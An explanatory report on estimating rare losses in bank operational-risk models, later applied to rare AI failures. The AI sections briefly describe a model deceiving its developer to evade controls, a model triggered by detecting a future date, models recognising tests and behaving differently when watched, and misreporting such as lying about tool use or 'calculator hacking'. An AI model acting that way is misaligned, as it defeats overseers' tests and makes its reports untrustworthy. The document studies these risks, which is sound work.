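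Böcker and Sprittulla, in *Operational VAR*, greatly reduced the formula's error by refining it for cases where the average loss is finite, which excludes tail parameters of 1 or more. Opdyke found that a widely used version of the approximation has a discontinuity that can noticeably bias capital estimates, whether the average loss is finite or infinite.

Degen and colleagues call the practical importance of such formulas "questionable". That is a fair criticism of the formula as a replacement for the full model, since a bank with a working simulation had little need for a less exact answer. The formula is more useful for explaining which assumptions produce the result.

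### Linked losses

Both the simulation and the approximation rely on the assumptions that, within each category, one loss does not make another more or less likely and every loss comes from the same severity distribution. The number of losses in a year must also be unrelated to their size.

Legal claims can violate all of these assumptions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some banks approved mortgages carelessly, and a wave of claims followed. Ames and colleagues point out that these claims arose from the same practice, so they were not independent, and their number was linked to their size. Such claims belong to the category for improper treatment of clients or faulty products. The assumptions were therefore weakest in the category that probably contributed most to operational risk capital.

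In an extreme case, dependence between claims can double the example bank's one-in-a-thousand-year loss. Suppose the bank faces exactly ten claims every year, all from the same misconduct and all the same size, and that this size still follows the Pareto distribution with a tail parameter of 0.7. The annual total is then ten times a single random loss. The 99.9th percentile of a single loss is about €126 million, so the 99.9th percentile of the total is about €1.26 billion, twice the original figure. The average annual loss is unchanged. Real claims are rarely identical, but a model that assumed independence would miss this increase completely.

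US supervisors questioned the independence assumption. In their annual stress tests, they asked banks to model operational losses as dependent on economic conditions such as unemployment or stock market volatility. Losses that rise together in a recession are not independent, so the same bank could assume independence in its capital model but not in its stress test.

The Federal Reserve generally accepted capital models in which a bank added together all the losses with a common trigger and treated them as one event, even if they were spread over several years or business lines. Twenty related settlements of €5 million each would become a single loss of €100 million. This makes it more reasonable to assume that the losses are independent, but someone has to decide which losses share a trigger. It also leaves the bank with one observation instead of twenty.

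## Did banks have enough loss data?

Banks had plenty of data on ordinary losses, but far too little on the rare, enormous ones that determined their capital. A large bank with 10 or 15 years of records had to estimate a loss that it would expect to exceed only once in a thousand years. It fitted a curve to its recorded losses and extended the curve far beyond them. Curves that fit the recorded losses similarly well could give capital figures that differed by a factor of ten.

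### How many losses would be enough?

Under the single-loss approximation, the capital figure for a bank with N losses a year is the size that only one loss in 1,000 × N exceeds. To read that figure directly from its records, without extending a curve, the bank needs about 1,000 × N recorded losses before it can expect to see even one that large. The example bank has ten losses a year above €1 million, so it would need 10,000 losses but would have only 100 after ten years.

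Recording smaller losses doesn't help, because the number of losses the bank needs rises in proportion to the number it records each year. If the bank lowers its threshold and records 100 losses a year, it needs 100,000 losses, which still take a thousand years to collect.

Even then, one loss of the right size would not give an accurate estimate. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) calculates how many losses a bank would need to get within 10% of the true figure. A bank with ten losses a year from a lognormal distribution would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records. The paper's formula gives about two million for the example bank, whose Pareto distribution has a heavier tail.

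A few freak events can also ruin an estimate taken directly from the records. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) points out that in a set of 5,000 losses, only five lie above the 99.9th percentile, so five extraordinary losses that will never recur are enough to make the estimate meaningless.

The shortage of data was worst for the kinds of loss that accounted for most of the money. Shevchenko and Peters reproduce figures that US regulators collected from 23 banks in 2004. External fraud made up 39% of the losses by number but only 5% of the money lost. Improper treatment of clients and faulty products made up 9% of the losses and 80% of the money. Two-thirds of all the money lost came from client-related losses that belonged to none of the eight standard business lines, and the 23 banks together had only about 73 of these a year.

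In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data they had. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules.

A bank that fits a curve needs far fewer losses, provided it has chosen the right kind of curve. For a Pareto distribution, the usual way to estimate the tail parameter ξ is to divide each loss by the threshold, take the natural logarithm, and average the results. With n losses, the standard error is about ξ/√n. If the example bank's true tail parameter is 0.7, then 100 losses give a standard error of 0.07, and the estimate will usually fall between about 0.56 and 0.84, which correspond to capital of €174 million and €2.3 billion. After a hundred years of records, the capital range would still be about €420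 million to €950 million.

Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, found that some severity distributions needed far more losses than others to produce a comparably stable capital figure, and that one of the most flexible distributions was especially unstable. Larsen, who worked at Deutsche Bank, also noted that national regulators had begun to ask for separate models of a bank's local subsidiaries, which divided the few large losses into even smaller groups.

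### Estimates from real losses

The Basel Committee's 2002 survey gave researchers their first good data on the largest operational losses. *The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analysed more than 47,000 losses from the 89 banks that took part. It pooled the losses by business line and compared conventional insurance distributions with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that can model losses above a high threshold separately from the rest. The extreme value model described the largest losses well.

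The *Research Paper on Operational Risk* (2014) quotes Moscadelli's explanation that operational losses have "two souls". Frequent small losses and rare large ones often behave so differently that no single conventional distribution describes both. A curve fitted to all the losses takes its shape mostly from the small ones, because there are so many more of them.

The 47,000 losses came from a single year, so Moscadelli had only 89 bank-years of data from which to estimate a one-in-a-thousand-year event.

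De Fontnouvelle and colleagues studied six of these banks individually, choosing ones whose records seemed relatively complete. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to all of each bank's losses and got tail parameters between 0.87 and 1.28, but the fit was poor at four of the six banks. Three banks had enough data to analyse losses from improper treatment of clients and faulty products separately. The distribution passed the goodness-of-fit test at all three, with tail parameters from 1.25 to 1.46. Despite the good fit, those values imply an unreasonable amount of capital, several times the $5 billion that a tail parameter of 1 gave for a bank with $100 billion of assets.

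The researchers then used only each bank's largest losses, between 30 and 200 of them. The averaging method tends to overstate the tail parameter in small samples, and the bias grows roughly in proportion to the number of losses used. To correct for this, they repeated the estimate with different numbers of losses, drew a line through the results, and extended it back to zero losses. The corrected estimates ran from 0.50 to 0.86, with 0.68 for the six banks combined. The best reason to believe these lower figures is that an earlier study by the same researchers and a colleague, using publicly reported losses and a different method, had given about 0.65.

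De Fontnouvelle and colleagues' results seem more sensitive to the number of losses used than they concluded. They found the results not highly sensitive, but when they used a quarter as many losses, one bank's estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.31 and another's rose from 0.86 to 1.03. The second change would raise the example bank's capital from €2.75 billion to about €13 billion.

They also could not rule out a thin tail at any of the six banks. They classed the lognormal distribution as thin-tailed, though other researchers count it as heavy-tailed. In their main simulation, the median bank needed capital of 0.47% of its assets with a Pareto tail and 0.07% with a lognormal one. For a bank with $100 billion of assets, that is $468 million or $70 million. The gap was much smaller when they let the number of losses vary more from year to year.

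Since the statistical tests could not determine which result was right, the researchers also judged plausibility against a benchmark of 0.6% of assets, which they derived from a 2001 Basel Committee study of the operational risk capital that banks reported. The Pareto figure was reasonably close to the benchmark, and the lognormal figure was far below it. In a published comment on their work, Andrew Kuritzkes also considered the lognormal figures too low to be reasonable.

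This argument is partly circular. Banks were supposed to use loss data to work out how much capital they needed, but the argument relies partly on an existing view of that amount to interpret the data. There was other evidence for a heavy tail, including the shape of the losses when plotted, and Kuritzkes found the case as a whole persuasive. But a tail is heavy whether its parameter is 0.5 or 0.86, and a bank needs to know the parameter to work out its capital.

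### The example bank again

The table shows what happens to the example bank when only the tail parameter changes.

| Tail parameter | Median loss | Average loss | One-in-a-thousand-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | €1.4 million | €2.0 million | €100 million |
| 0.70 | €1.6 million | €3.3 million | €631 million |
| 0.86 | €1.8 million | €7.1 million | €2.75 billion |
| 1.00 | €2.0 million | Infinite | €10 billion |
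| 1.28 | €2.4 million | Infinite | €132 billion |

The median loss rises by less than half between 0.50 and 1.00, while the capital figure rises a hundredfold. Across the range that de Fontnouvelle and colleagues found at their six banks, 0.50 to 0.86, capital rises 27-fold. Kuritzkes did a similar calculation for a hypothetical bank with 20 losses a year above $1 million and got figures from $208 million to $4.3 billion.

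The bank could not reliably tell from its own records which row it was in. Out of 100 losses, it should expect about four above €10 million if its tail parameter is 0.70, and about seven if it is 0.86. If it has recorded five, that result is about equally likely in either case, so the count barely helps the bank choose between €631 million and €2.75 billion. The exact sizes of the five losses would help a little, but then the capital figure would depend on the details of five events.

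### What does an infinite average mean?

For the example bank, the average loss is €1 million divided by (1 − ξ), where ξ is the tail parameter. The average is €10 million when ξ is 0.9, €100 million when it is 0.99, and infinite when it is 1 or above. In that last case each loss is still finite, but the average of the recorded losses never settles as the records grow, because eventually another loss is large enough to pull it up again.

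Setting a limit on the size of a loss shows this. With a tail parameter of 1, the example bank's average loss is €7.9 million if no loss can exceed €1 billion, and €14.8 million if the limit is €1 trillion. The average keeps rising as the limit is raised.

Such a curve still has a 99.9th percentile, so a bank could report a capital figure as usual. But the bank's expected losses would be infinite, so it could not calculate or deduct them. An AI risk threshold could be set on expected harm instead of a percentile, but if AI harms followed such a curve, expected harm would also be infinite, however small the chance of an incident.

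A bank's true average loss must be finite, because its shareholders and creditors can lose only what the bank is worth. An infinite average comes from extending the loss curve beyond that limit. *Robust quantification of the exposure to operational risk* recommends capping the largest possible single loss, which makes the results more stable and less dependent on the choice of distribution.

This is sensible, but somebody has to choose the limit. If the example bank has a tail parameter of 1, its capital figure is exactly €5 billion when it assumes that no loss can exceed €5 billion, and €8 billion when it raises that limit to €8 billion. The modeller has replaced an uncertain tail parameter with an uncertain limit, but managers and supervisors can debate a limit without knowing any statistics.

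### Three capital figures from the same losses

Ames and colleagues describe a real case from a US bank whose identity they disguised. The bank had fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of losses. The distribution has two parameters, one for the typical size of a loss and one for the spread of sizes around it. To fit the distribution, a computer tries different pairs of values and scores each pair by its likelihood, which is how probable the recorded losses would be if those values were correct.

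Ames and colleagues compare this to climbing a hill to find the highest point. When the data are good, the hill has one sharp peak. At this bank, the top was a long, nearly level ridge, and the pairs of values along it were statistically indistinguishable. One pair gave a capital figure of $500 million, another $1 billion and a third $5 billion.

Such a ridge can form because banks record only losses above some minimum size. Above that minimum, a distribution with a low typical loss and a wide spread can look almost the same as one with a higher typical loss and a narrower spread. The two differ below the minimum, where banks have no records, and among enormous losses, which almost no bank has experienced. A small change in the data can then move the highest point far along the ridge, which Ames and colleagues say was "all too common" in practice.

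Modellers usually stabilise estimates by removing outliers or giving them less weight. In operational risk, however, the outliers are the best evidence about the tail. Playing them down makes a bank's capital figure steadier but leaves out much of what the bank knows about disasters, while keeping them means the figure may jump whenever a new one occurs.

### Other banks' losses

Banks could get more data by sharing it. A bank that has had no large losses can't tell from its own records whether it has good controls or has been lucky, but in a shared pool it can also see other banks' losses. The largest pool belonged to ORX, an industry association that had collected loss data since 2002. By early 2014, according to Ames and colleagues, ORX had 65 member firms in 20 countries and data on about 350,000 losses, each above €20,000.

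Even so, the pool was small for the purpose. If all 65 firms had contributed from the start, it would have held fewer than 800 bank-years. Pooling also works properly only if the banks are similar and their losses are independent. A 2008 survey by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee) found that loss frequency differed significantly between regions, even after adjusting for the size of the business. The typical Japanese bank had far fewer losses than banks elsewhere.

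External records also tend to omit the worst losses, those that destroy a bank. In 1995, a rogue trader bankrupted Barings, a British bank, by losing £827 million, or about $1.3 billion. Shevchenko and Peters note that external data usually leave out firms that have collapsed.

Pooling also allowed one bank's misconduct to raise another bank's capital. Suppose the example bank has 100 losses of its own, which give an estimated tail parameter of 0.7, and adds a €5 billion penalty that another bank paid. The estimate rises to about 0.78, and the capital figure roughly doubles, from €631 million to about €1.3 billion. In practice the bank would also add many smaller losses from the pool, which would dilute the effect.

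Ames and colleagues explain that the LIBOR penalties could drive the capital figures of banks that had no part in setting the rate. They write that losses that enrich one bank's data can look like "data infection" to another. To protect its members, ORX removed identifying details from the losses it shared, leaving only the region, business line and event type. A bank that suspected a huge loss was irrelevant to its own business therefore had little evidence for excluding it, and regulators were sceptical of purely statistical arguments.

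A penalty can also make the whole industry safer, because other banks tighten their controls in response. The models did not include this effect, so a new record loss raised capital requirements even for banks that had just reduced their risk.

A loss plausible at a global bank may be impossible at a small one, so a bank also has to scale outside loss data to its own business before using it. Torresetti and Nordio warned in *Scaling operational loss data and its systemic risk implications* that skipping this step could distort banks' capital charges and possibly create a risk to the whole banking system.

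### The case for collecting the data

Loss data were more useful for comparing types of loss than for calculating capital. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that heavy-tailed distributions fitted many categories of loss well, and that the categories ranked in roughly the same order of severity at all six banks. The category covering improper treatment of clients and faulty products consistently had one of the heaviest tails, and employment and workplace safety had one of the thinnest. A bank could use that ranking to decide where to improve its controls, even if it did not know the true tail parameter.

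Supporters of extreme value theory accepted that it extrapolates beyond observed losses. The *Research Paper on Operational Risk* reproduces their defence that it makes the best use of the few extreme losses available. That is a good reason to prefer it to cruder methods, but even the best available estimate can be too uncertain to set a capital requirement.

Collecting loss data was also useful apart from the models. Ames and colleagues argue that the habit of recording even modest losses helped make staff aware of operational risk. When de Fontnouvelle and colleagues presented their work at a 2004 conference, one participant suggested raising the minimum size for recorded losses to save money. Another, Ken Abbott, replied that a small loss may reveal a faulty process that could cause a very large loss in other circumstances. A €20,000 error may therefore be well worth investigating to prevent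 future losses, even though it barely helps to estimate the 99.9th percentile.

Critics of the data did not necessarily want to give up on it. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016) found that the formula proposed to replace internal models generally gave more variable results across banks than fitting the loss data did. All three researchers worked for banks and had been among those who called the earlier problems insurmountable.

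Ames and colleagues suggested that a bank could estimate its 95th percentile loss, which it should exceed about once in 20 years, and regulators could set a multiplier to convert that into a 99.9% figure. Ten or 15 years of records are much closer to enough for estimating a 95th percentile than a 99.9th. Regulators would still have to choose the multiplier, and the right one depends on how heavy the tail is.

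## What can AI incidents and tests show about rare failures?

AI developers have nothing comparable to banks' decade or more of records on ordinary losses, but unlike banks, they can run the same system millions of times and count its failures. These tests can measure how often fairly common failures happen, and can set an upper limit on the rate of narrow failures that testers know how to provoke. They can't show that the annual probability of a catastrophe is below one in a thousand, because that would take about 3,000 years of failure-free operation under unchanged conditions.

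### Incident records

To draw an exceedance curve from past events, a modeller needs to know how many there were, how large each was, and how much activity produced them. Public collections of AI incidents provide poor data on all three. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm, mostly from the press, and the OECD's incident monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. Neither will include failures that companies noticed and fixed privately. A rise in entries could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are more interested in it. Banks had a much better starting point because they took their loss records from their own accounts.

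The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader, but Jackson and colleagues note that it lists potential risks alongside observed ones and that many entries overlap. People can use it to identify what could go wrong, but not to count past failures.

Mandatory reporting may eventually produce better data. California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Most of California's categories cover only incidents that cause harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers can leave other near misses unreported, though these would be far more numerous. The state's first anonymised summary is not due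 until 2027.

It can also be hard to decide whether an event meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. A billion-dollar theft by human hackers who used a model as an assistant would probably not qualify, because the law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But whether one qualifying event has already happened makes little difference to the estimate of annual risk.

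### The rule of three

Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. A statistician who has seen n trials without a failure can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance of 5%, so the upper bound on p solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

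p ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n years without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its annual probability of failure is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Showing that the probability is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 years without a failure. A thousand years would not be enough, because a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand would get through them without a failure 37% of the time. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test has to last about 4,700 years.

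OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by the end of 2026 the world had about four years of experience with widely used chatbots. If none of those years had included an event on SB 53's scale, the upper bound on the annual probability would be 53%. This figure comes from the exact equation because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials. If one of the four years had included such an event, the bound would be 75%. These bounds show how little four years of experience can rule out, and are not estimates of the risk.

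A trial can be a single conversation instead of a year. A developer could test three million conversations, find no failures, and conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million. But Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At two billion a day, a rate of one in a million would mean 2,000 failures daily. Nearly all would do little damage, and the test doesn't measure how often one would lead to a disaster. That estimate has to come from expert-based risk models.

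### What software engineers already knew

Safety engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. An observer would need 999 years without failure to be 99.9% sure of getting through the next one. This is fewer than 3,000 because it is a best estimate and not a 95% bound, but waiting 999 years is just as impractical.

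The observer can start from a more favourable opinion if evidence supports it, such as the success of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini found that this helps less than people expect. If a company has built n products by the same method and all of them succeeded, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An AI developer that had released ten models without a catastrophe could claim an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the next would also avoid one, but only if the new model were similar enough to the old ones.

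Repairing each fault as it appears also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time between failures by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to find out is to run another long test.

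In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Aviation and nuclear regulators dealt with this by not requiring the proof. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours did not cover software faults, for which certifiers relied on good engineering practice. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it appeared.

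### Why copies of a model are not separate trials

For some failures, running 3,000 copies of a model for one year can replace a 3,000-year test. If the copies receive unrelated requests, each one adds evidence about how often a typical request goes wrong.

Pooling the records of many copies does not work for failures that depend on something all the copies share, such as the date, a new tool or a method of attack that spreads online. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A million copies running in 2026 would not reveal this. Or suppose 3,000 copies run for a year in which there is a one-in-100 chance of an event that makes every copy fail. There is a 99% chance that none fails. Counting that result as 3,000 separate years without failure would put the annual risk below one in 1,000, when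 it is actually one in 100.

Even separately built systems fail together more often than their designers expect. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. A developer that uses one AI model to check another can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail without evidence that they fail independently.

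Testing for that evidence raises the original problem again. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of about three in 100 million hours, which is over 300 times too low.

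### Counting failures in realistic use

OpenAI has tested whether a developer can predict failure rates before a release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. In the new replies, they counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about tool use, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

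The forecasts were good for fairly common failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

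A much simpler forecast, which assumed the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was better mainly in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about before a release. It beat the simpler forecast in eight of those 11 categories.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends it for "non-tail risks". A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

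### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Researchers have to extrapolate beyond the failures they have observed, as banks did with losses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used extreme value theory, which bank modellers had applied to banks' largest losses.

Jones and colleagues measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to that request. A request that looks safe after one try may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. They then studied how the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises as the set grows.

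The researchers converted each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of requests. If the highest probability is written as 10^−k, each tenfold increase in requests divides k by the same amount. In the invented example below, k halves each time, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1.

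| Number of different requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, yet the forecast shows trouble ahead.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with generated requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Most of the experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate this probability directly from the model, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

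The extreme value method's forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores and so assumed that −log p is lognormal, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true figure 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. Lognormal curves had also produced low estimates for banks.

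The AI researchers had two advantages over the banks. They could generate the 90,000 requests and check their forecasts, whereas no bank could wait a thousand years to check its capital figure. They were also forecasting a probability, which can't exceed 1, so its average can't be infinite, as average losses could be in bank models. But the method forecasts only how often a behaviour occurs. Banks also had to estimate how large a loss could be. For AI, that would mean estimating harm, such as how many deaths would follow from a dangerous answer, which can't be done by collecting more chatbot answers.

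Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000. Going from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion is a factor of a million. On a logarithmic plot, that doubles the length of the line beyond the data, and nobody has checked the second half. Their argument that this takes only slightly more extrapolation therefore seems optimistic.

### Work since 2025

Much of the research in 2026 has tried to measure small probabilities with less testing. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internals to make an unsafe version, collected harmful answers from it, and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to give them. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500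 samples.

They also showed that a single try can be misleading. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they produced only their most likely reply. With 10,000 tries per request, the shares of requests that drew a harmful answer rose to 74% and 64%. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

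*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's internals. It splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 tests and worked on two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the researchers tested it only on excessive length and, for open models, repetition. The results also varied greatly with how the researchers generated the prompts, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

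*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst result on a large one. If this works widely, developers could make a system easier to assess as well as safer, whereas banks have no similar way to make their losses easier to forecast.

### What breaks the extrapolation

All these methods depend on the future resembling the test. A bank's business changed over the decades it would have taken to collect enough losses, and AI changes much faster. Williams and colleagues used data from four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026, and the record of failures has to start again with each new model. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

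People also change how they use a model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. When the researchers replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is a modest loss of accuracy for ordinary chat, but old conversations could be a much worse guide once a model gains a new ability, such as control of a user's computer.

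Attackers cause a more serious problem because they don't choose requests at random. They try different requests and keep what works. If one request in ten million gets past a safeguard, a random sample will probably miss it, but once an attacker finds and shares it, others can use it every time. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. A failure rate measured on those attackers' requests therefore can't serve as an upper bound on how often a determined group succeeds.

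Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. If a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 of 3,000 clean tests show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 10% on its failure rate, instead of 0.1%.

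This is a worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted or change its behaviour. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of alignment tests. Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues. The model labelled about 5% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. But grading those conversations for deception relies on models reasoning openly, which Williams and colleagues warn future models may not do.

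### Claims that tests can support

A developer can make a sound numerical claim about a narrow, repeatable failure if it fixes the model version, the safeguards and the way testers choose their requests. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no failures, the failure rate under those conditions is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For xAI's limit of one failure in 20 restricted requests, about 60 attempts without a failure are enough to show that a model meets it at the same confidence level. The developer must repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the safeguards.

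Tests are also good at finding safeguards that have stopped working. When a filter is missing, most of the requests it should stop get through, so sending a few test requests a day through the affected route would probably have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters within a week.

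## Did scenario analysis make up for missing losses?

Scenario analysis let banks consider disasters they had never experienced, but it didn't give them a reliable estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. A bank asked its own managers and specialists how often a severe event might happen and what it would cost. Their answers depended on how the bank phrased the question, and managers often had a reason to keep the figures low. Scenario analysis was better at finding weak controls. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rely on the same kind of judgement, with even fewer past losses to check it against.

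### How a scenario exercise worked

Of the 42 banks in the Basel Committee's 2009 survey, 90% held workshops to develop their scenarios, 69% interviewed people individually and 19% sent out questionnaires. Many used more than one method.

Scenario workshops often started from a loss at another bank. *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital* (Dutta and Babbel, 2014) gives the example of a bank that learns of a $50 million fraud elsewhere. Its experts study how the fraud happened, compare the other bank's circumstances with their own, and conclude that their bank should expect to lose $20 million to a similar fraud once every ten years.

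A single loss estimate is not enough to fit a curve, so a bank could also ask its experts for a bad case. In an invented example, the experts expect an event once in ten years, with a typical loss of €20 million and a worst loss of €100 million. The modeller fits a lognormal distribution with a median of €20 million. At one event every ten years, the one-in-a-thousand-year loss is the size that one event in 100 exceeds. The estimate of that loss depends heavily on what "worst" means.

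| What the experts meant by "worst" | One-in-a-thousand-year loss |
|---|---|
| One event in 10 costs more | €371 million |
| One event in 20 costs more | €195 million |
| One event in 100 costs more | €100 million |

If the facilitator doesn't say which meaning applies, two experts who agree completely about the risk can give answers that lead to very different amounts of capital.

Banks accepted this because they had so few large losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of its June 2011 guidelines, counted fewer than 40 losses above €100 million in three years of records from 41 banks. At many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about 20 to one. Seven Japanese banks had recorded only 11 losses of €5 million or more between them, and scenarios directly contributed a median of 84% of Japanese banks' operational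 risk capital.

### Merging scenarios with loss data

Dutta and Babbel explain that the obvious method, fitting one curve to recorded and imagined losses together, makes the imagined losses look too frequent. If a bank has five years of records and adds a loss that it expects once in ten years, the model treats that loss as a once-in-five-years event. A once-in-a-century loss becomes 20 times too frequent. Early attempts to combine the two kinds of data typically gave absurd results, such as capital of 1,000 times the total value of the firm.

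Some banks instead made two estimates of how often losses occur, one from their own records and one from outside data, and took a weighted average. According to *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009), the weight often came from an expert or an ad hoc procedure. If a bank's own records suggest 0.2 losses a year and outside data suggest 0.6, equal weights give 0.4, but there may be no good reason to weight them equally.

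Bayesian inference derives the weights from how uncertain each source is. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions*, use it to combine all three sources. If λ is the bank's true average number of losses a year, the method multiplies three things for each possible value of λ:

probability of λ given all the evidence ∝ (probability of λ across the industry) × (probability of the bank's records, given λ) × (probability of the expert's answer, given λ)

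In one example, industry data suggest an average of 0.5 losses a year, with a two-thirds chance that the bank's own rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. An expert at the bank estimates 0.7, and the standard deviation of such opinions is half the true rate. The bank has no losses in its first four years and ten losses in the next eleven years. The researchers simulated these records with a true rate of 0.6, so we can see which estimate is closest.

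Without the expert, the estimate is (3.41 + number of losses) / (6.81 + number of years). The industry data therefore count as much as 6.81 years of the bank's own experience. Adding the expert makes the formula more complicated, but it gives these results:

| Evidence | Estimate after 4 years | Estimate after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's records only | 0 | 0.67 |
| Records and industry data | 0.32 | 0.61 |
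| Records, industry data and an expert who says 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Records, industry data and an expert who says 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

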